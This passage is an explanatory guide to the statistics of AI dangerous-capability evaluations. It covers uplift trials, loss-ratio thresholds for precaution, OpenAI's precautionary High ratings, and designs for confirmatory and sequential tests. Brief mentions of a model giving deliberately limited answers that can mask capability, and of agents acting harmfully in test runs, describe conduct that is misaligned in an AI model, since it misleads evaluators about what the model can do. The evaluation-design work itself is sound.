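Better advice from a model helps only if the novice obtains it and can use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often outscored novices using them. After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a median of only 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, but this narrow range reflects agreement among forecasters, and a trial's result could vary much more. If the true rate were 7%, a new AI arm of 77 people could easily have anywhere from 2 to 10 successes.

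No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. The SecureBio and RAND analysis compares advice from old and new models but does not measure whether people succeed with it.

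## Decide whether to act now and design the confirmatory test

In the earlier trial with 15 successes against 5, the researchers had picked the best of 20 outcomes. A reader who gave each outcome a 5% chance of a real uplift beforehand ended with a 31% probability that this one was real. The finding is then more likely to be false than true, so the researchers should not announce that AI helps with this task. But 31% may be enough reason to take precautions, because that decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

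### When precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the harm is real. If a team takes a precaution and the harm is not real, it loses C_A, the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the harm is real, it loses C_M, the cost of a missed harm. The expected losses are (1 − p) × C_A from acting and p × C_M from waiting, so acting is better when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_A

Writing L for the loss ratio, C_M/C_A, this becomes p/(1 − p) > 1/L, or

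p > 1/(1 + L)

| Loss ratio | Precaution is worth its cost above a probability of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Kaur derives the same rule as a condition for releasing a model, which is that the odds of harm must be at most 1/L.

The rule assumes that the precaution prevents the entire loss. If a filter would prevent only half of it, the threshold at a loss ratio of 100 roughly doubles, to 2%.

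One harm can have several loss ratios because precautions differ in price. Suppose a missed harm would cost $100 million. Extra monitoring for $100,000 is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.1%, a $1 million filter if it is above 1%, and withholding the model for six months, at a cost of $50 million, if it is above 33%. If the probability is 31%, the team should add the monitoring and the filter but release the model.

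A release that the developer cannot undo has a higher loss ratio. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, argues that a few months at elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later, but that this reasoning fails for releases nobody can roll back. If a follow-up trial takes six months, a harmful model behind a company's own interface does damage for those six months, but one whose weights anyone can download might do damage for two years. Delaying either release causes the same loss, so the loss ratio is four times as high for the second model. If the ratio is 100 for the first model, the threshold drops from 1% for the first to 0.25% for the second.

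The loss ratio is the weakest part of the calculation. In its 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and without knowing that, nobody can estimate how bad a missed harm would be. Under the rule, a large enough ratio also justifies acting on any suspicion. At 100,000 to 1, a one in 100,000 probability of harm is enough to justify acting, and no evaluation can estimate probabilities that small.

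It is often easier to calculate how large the loss ratio must be to justify precaution than to estimate the ratio itself. If the probability that the harm is real is 31%, precaution is worthwhile when missing the harm is at least 0.69/0.31 = 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people could agree that help with a biological weapon meets this threshold, even if they disagree about whether the true ratio is 50 or 5,000.

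### How much evidence a clean result must supply

At a loss ratio of 100, the reader's original 5% estimate was already above the 1% threshold. Precaution was therefore justified before the trial produced results, and more testing is mainly useful for finding out whether the team can lift the precaution.

Under Kaur's rule, a clean result must lower the odds of harm from O₀ to 1/L, so the evidence must be strong enough to divide those odds by L × O₀.

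| Starting probability of harm | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |
| 1% | None needed | About 1 | 10 |

For benchmarks, Kaur's sample sizes convert these factors into numbers of prompts. For a trial, you can calculate the factor from the power. A one-sided 5% test gives a non-significant result 95% of the time if there is no effect, and with probability 1 − power if the effect is real. A non-significant result therefore divides the odds of a real effect by 0.95/(1 − power). This factor is only 4.75 at the usual 80% power, but 19 at the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

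Suppose the reader at 31% wants to test whether AI raises a success rate from 10% to 20%, and the loss ratio is 100. The starting odds are 0.45, and the result has to lower them to 0.01, a factor of 45. A non-significant result does that only if the trial has about 98% power, which takes roughly 341 people per arm rather than the usual 157.

The exact counts can be more informative than the word "non-significant". If a trial with 157 people per arm ended with 16 successes in each, that result would be about 55 times as probable under the best-fitting rates with no difference as under the best-fitting rates 10 points apart. This would bring the probability of a 10-point difference to just below 1%. An observed difference of 5 points, though also non-significant, would leave that probability far above 1%.

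### Should the cost of error affect the standard of evidence?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, a safety researcher should be willing to report a catastrophic harm on weaker evidence than they would need to report a trivial one.

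Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who face its consequences. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions that require different standards of evidence. The monitoring, the filter and the delayed release above had thresholds of 0.1%, 1% and 33%. A researcher who reports only "harm" or "no harm" chooses one threshold for everyone.

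Rudner had anticipated this reply. He would say that a scientist must accept that 31% is the right figure before reporting it as the probability, which again means deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000. Scientists make choices long before they calculate a probability, and many of those choices trade missed harms against false alarms. Her main example was dioxin research, in which pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes a missed harm less likely and a false alarm more likely. A regulator who receives only the final estimate cannot undo that choice.

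AI developers make the same kind of choice when they score a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, so this rule could raise its score by up to 30 percentage points. The rule is sensible if missing a dangerous model is worse than overestimating a safe one, but someone who wanted a neutral estimate of the model's accuracy would score those answers differently.

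Choosing a significance level also involves judging how bad each kind of error would be. The 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, for example, prioritises avoiding false positives. An evaluator more worried about missing a harm has good reason to choose a higher threshold. The guidelines also recommend treating p-values as a continuous measure and reporting them exactly, which is close to Jeffrey's advice.

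Jeffrey was right about the final report, because an evaluator does not know every decision that readers will make with it. But Douglas's objection means that the probability alone is not enough. Researchers should also publish the counts under more than one scoring rule, so that readers who weigh the consequences differently can recalculate.

### The cost of repeated false alarms

At a threshold of 1%, up to 99 of every 100 precautions may be unnecessary. This is worthwhile if the one harm they prevent is as bad as 100 false alarms combined, but only as long as the burden of each false alarm stays small.

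A team that tests 20 harmless outcomes for each release at the 5% level will get one false alarm per release on average. If it adds a filter after each alarm and never removes one, users will have more and more legitimate questions refused. Righetti lists this among the drawbacks of safeguards and expects the problem to grow as models become more useful to scientists.

False alarms can also make people slower to respond to the next alarm. Suppose that each false alarm lowers the chance that a team acts on a later, real harm by one percentage point. With a loss ratio of 100, that one point adds an expected loss as large as the false alarm's own. The total loss from a false alarm therefore doubles, which lowers the loss ratio to 50 and raises the threshold for acting from 1% to 2%. The one-point figure is invented, but the example shows that a small loss of trust matters a great deal when the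 stakes are high.

These drawbacks are a reason to describe each precaution accurately, give it a review date, and fund the test that could justify ending it. Saying "we are adding a filter while we check" damages an evaluator's credibility less than announcing a danger that the next trial contradicts.

### How OpenAI has acted without confirmation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical, each with its own safeguards. OpenAI has several times assigned a model to a level without claiming to have shown that it belonged there.

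In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but treated it as High as a precaution. Its safeguards included refusals of suspicious requests and a system that flagged possible misuse for expert review. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards.

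The evidence was mixed, and much of it came from small tests. The model did no better than its predecessors on 350 virology questions. SecureBio also gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. The model got 4 right, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. If the model's true success rate were also 15%, it would get at least 4 of 10 right about 5% of the time, so the difference is suggestive at best. The questions were also ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could set them back by months.

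OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been close to the High level, so a series of minor improvements could bring a model up to it. This is a good argument, and it did not depend on any one of these results. Comparing each model only with the one before can miss such a series of improvements. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone, and each new model adds 3 percentage points. A trial with 157 people per arm has only about 21% power to detect the first gain. After four models the total gain is 12 points, which the same trial would detect about 90% of the time if it compared the newest model with the internet alone.

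OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence. NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers.

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This level covers models that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI used three tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications in a sealed environment, and complete operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet the thresholds on all three. OpenAI describes meeting them as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests lack features such as active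 defenders, so it concluded only that it could not rule out High capability.

This procedure puts the burden of proof on safety, since a model that passes all three tests gets the safeguards without further proof. But requiring all three passes can let a dangerous model go without safeguards. If a truly High model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass all three only 73% of the time.

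Small differences can matter near a threshold. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges. Even if all 102 attempts per model were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +12 points. If the threshold lay between the two scores, which model passed could easily have been due to chance.

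Readers can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence, and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The post doesn't mention the lack of definitive evidence. The phrase "cannot rule out" is not much more informative, because it is compatible with a probability of 2% or of 60%. If a developer gave even a rough range, outsiders could judge whether its safeguards were proportionate.

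A developer may first say that it cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, and later say that the model has reached it. The later claim requires evidence that the model has the capability, whereas inconclusive tests are enough to support the first. Readers should look for new test results between the two statements, because a developer can also change its rating by judging the old results more cautiously.

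None of these precautions was set to expire automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology, seven months after it first did so for ChatGPT agent. That may well be right for more capable models, but a precaution carried over from one model to the next can last for years without anyone testing the original suspicion.

### Design the follow-up test

A confirmatory test of the 15-versus-5 result should use success on that one task as its primary endpoint. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers fix a single main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice before the trial starts. If they have to change the outcome later, they should report results for both the original and the new one.

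The first trial observed success rates of 30% and 10%. A follow-up needs about 49 people per arm to detect the same 20-point difference with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test. But significant results from small trials tend to be exaggerated, and the guidelines cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same power takes about 157 people per arm. If the true uplift is 10 points and the team recruits only 49 per arm, the follow-up will miss it about 60% of the time, and many readers will then conclude that the original finding was false.

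The guidelines allow a significance level less strict than 0.005 for direct replications, so 0.05 is defensible here if the follow-up repeats the original comparison.

If the first trial suggested that AI helps complete beginners more than other people, testing that subgroup difference takes roughly four times the sample needed to test for an overall effect, or more than 600 people per arm. A trial that recruits only beginners needs fewer people, and it tests whether AI helps them, which is usually the question that matters for safety.

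The confirmatory test should use new participants, or new runs if it tests an agent. Adding 107 people per arm to the original 50 and analysing all 157 together would carry into the second result the part of the first that was due to chance.

The confirmatory test should use the same model version as the original evaluation, so researchers should record the exact version and settings and, if possible, have the developer freeze them. Partway through SecureBio's testing of ChatGPT agent, the model apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after one short step. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, and nobody could tell from them how the original version would have done.

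A positive control, such as a third arm with an expert tutor, would show whether the task and time limit allow anyone to improve. If tutoring raised success from 10% to 50%, about 16 people per arm would be enough to detect it, so this check adds little to the cost. In an agent test, the positive control can be a model already known to misbehave in the scenario.

The guidelines advise giving the comparison group an interface that looks the same but has no AI features, so that the benefits of better software are not counted as AI uplift. Scorers should not know which arm each result came from. The main analysis should compare all participants by assigned arm, with a secondary analysis of those who actually used the AI as a check.

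**The plan should fix the analysis** by naming the test, the rules for excluding people and how to handle those who drop out, because researchers can get different results from the same data. The guidelines cite a large project in which researchers reanalysed published data. They reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of cases, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original.

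The team should also write down beforehand what it will do after each possible result. With 157 people per arm and a success rate near 10% without AI, an observed difference above about 6 points is statistically significant, and one below about 4 points rules out a 10-point uplift. If AI makes no difference, the trial has about a 90% chance of ruling out that uplift. A difference between about 4 and 6 points would neither be significant nor rule out the uplift, and the team should decide in advance whether it would then keep the precaution, lift it or recruit more people.

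These proposed guidelines draw on established practice in other fields, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials.

### Split the data or look at it repeatedly

When a second trial is impossible, researchers can split the data from the first. Before anyone looks at the results, they randomly set aside half of the participants' data. They search the other half freely, choose one hypothesis and test it once on the half they set aside. The p-value from that test needs no correction for the search, because the researchers could not have used those data to choose the hypothesis.

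Splitting the data into an exploratory half and a confirmatory half reduces power. Suppose a trial has 157 people per arm and 20 independent outcomes, and AI adds 10 points to one of them. The affected outcome will show the largest effect in the exploratory half only about 48% of the time, because one of the other 19 often looks larger by chance. When the right outcome is selected, the confirmatory half has about 54% power to confirm it, so the overall chance of success is about 26%. Testing all 20 outcomes on the full data with a Bonferroni correction would detect the effect about 37% of the time.

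Splitting is therefore a poor choice when researchers can list their outcomes in advance, but it is useful when they cannot, for example because they have to read agents' logs to learn what kinds of harm occur. In that case they should split by scenario instead of by run, since two runs of the same scenario are too similar to provide an independent test. Even so, both halves share any flaw in the trial, such as a faulty prompt or a biased scorer, which a new trial could correct.

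Sequential tests also save time by letting researchers look at the results several times and stop early, but they require a stricter threshold at each look. The thresholds below keep the total false-positive rate of a one-sided test at 5% over five evenly spaced looks.

| Share of the data collected | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.017 | 0.00005 |
| 40% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
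| 60% | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0.017 | 0.040 |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop at the first look but needs a much larger maximum sample. The O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict at first and needs only a few percent more people than a trial with a single analysis (about 162 per arm instead of 157). If the true uplift were 20 points, the O'Brien-Fleming trial would have about a 90% chance of stopping by the third look, with fewer than 100 people per arm. An estimate from a trial that stops early tends to be too high, because the trial stops when the difference happens to look large.

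Agent runs arrive one at a time, so a team may want to check the results after every run. Suppose it wants to know whether an agent acts harmfully in 15% of runs or in 5%. It starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after each harmful run and by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89 after each clean one. It reports the higher rate if the score reaches 20 and the lower rate if the score falls to 1/100. However often the team checks, the score will reach 20 in at most 1 in 20 tests if the true rate is 5%, and will fall to 1/100 in at most 1 in 100 tests if the true rate is 15%.

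The second limit comes from the loss ratio. If a team starts with even odds and considers a missed harm 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the results must divide the odds of the higher rate by 100 before the team reports the lower one. Three harmful runs at the start would be enough to report the higher rate, but reporting the lower one takes at least 42 runs. These limits hold only if the runs are independent. The team should choose a lower rate that it could accept in use, because a verdict of 5% does not establish safety.

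The 2026 guidelines also call for stopping rules, but only for problems with data quality, such as unusual dropout in one arm. A team that plans interim looks at the outcome needs to add a stopping rule for those looks and register it before the first one.

### When the model is replaced before the test ends

As Active Site's trial showed, new models can come out before a trial finishes, so most users may have moved to another model by the time a follow-up ends. The team then has three options.

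It can finish with the old model. This gives a clear answer about the original finding, which remains useful for the new model if the harm comes from knowledge or skill. A newer model will probably help novices at least as much as the old one, unless the developer has deliberately limited it, so a confirmed uplift is a good reason to keep precautions in place for the new model. A null result transfers less well, because the new model may be able to do what the old one could not. For harmful behaviour by agents, neither result transfers reliably, since training can make such behaviour more or less common.

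Switching everyone in the AI arm to the new model halfway through the trial is usually the worst option. If the old model adds 10 points and the new one adds 20, the combined estimate will be about 15, which isn't the effect of either model.

The third option is to add the new model as another arm and keep randomly assigning people to all the arms. Each model should be compared only with people who joined the internet-only arm during the same period, because the tools and advice available online also change. Testing two models side by side with 157 people in each of three arms requires 471 people, whereas two separate trials would require 628. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

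He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a developer starts only after a trial confirms the harm, users will have the dangerous model throughout the trial and for those months too.
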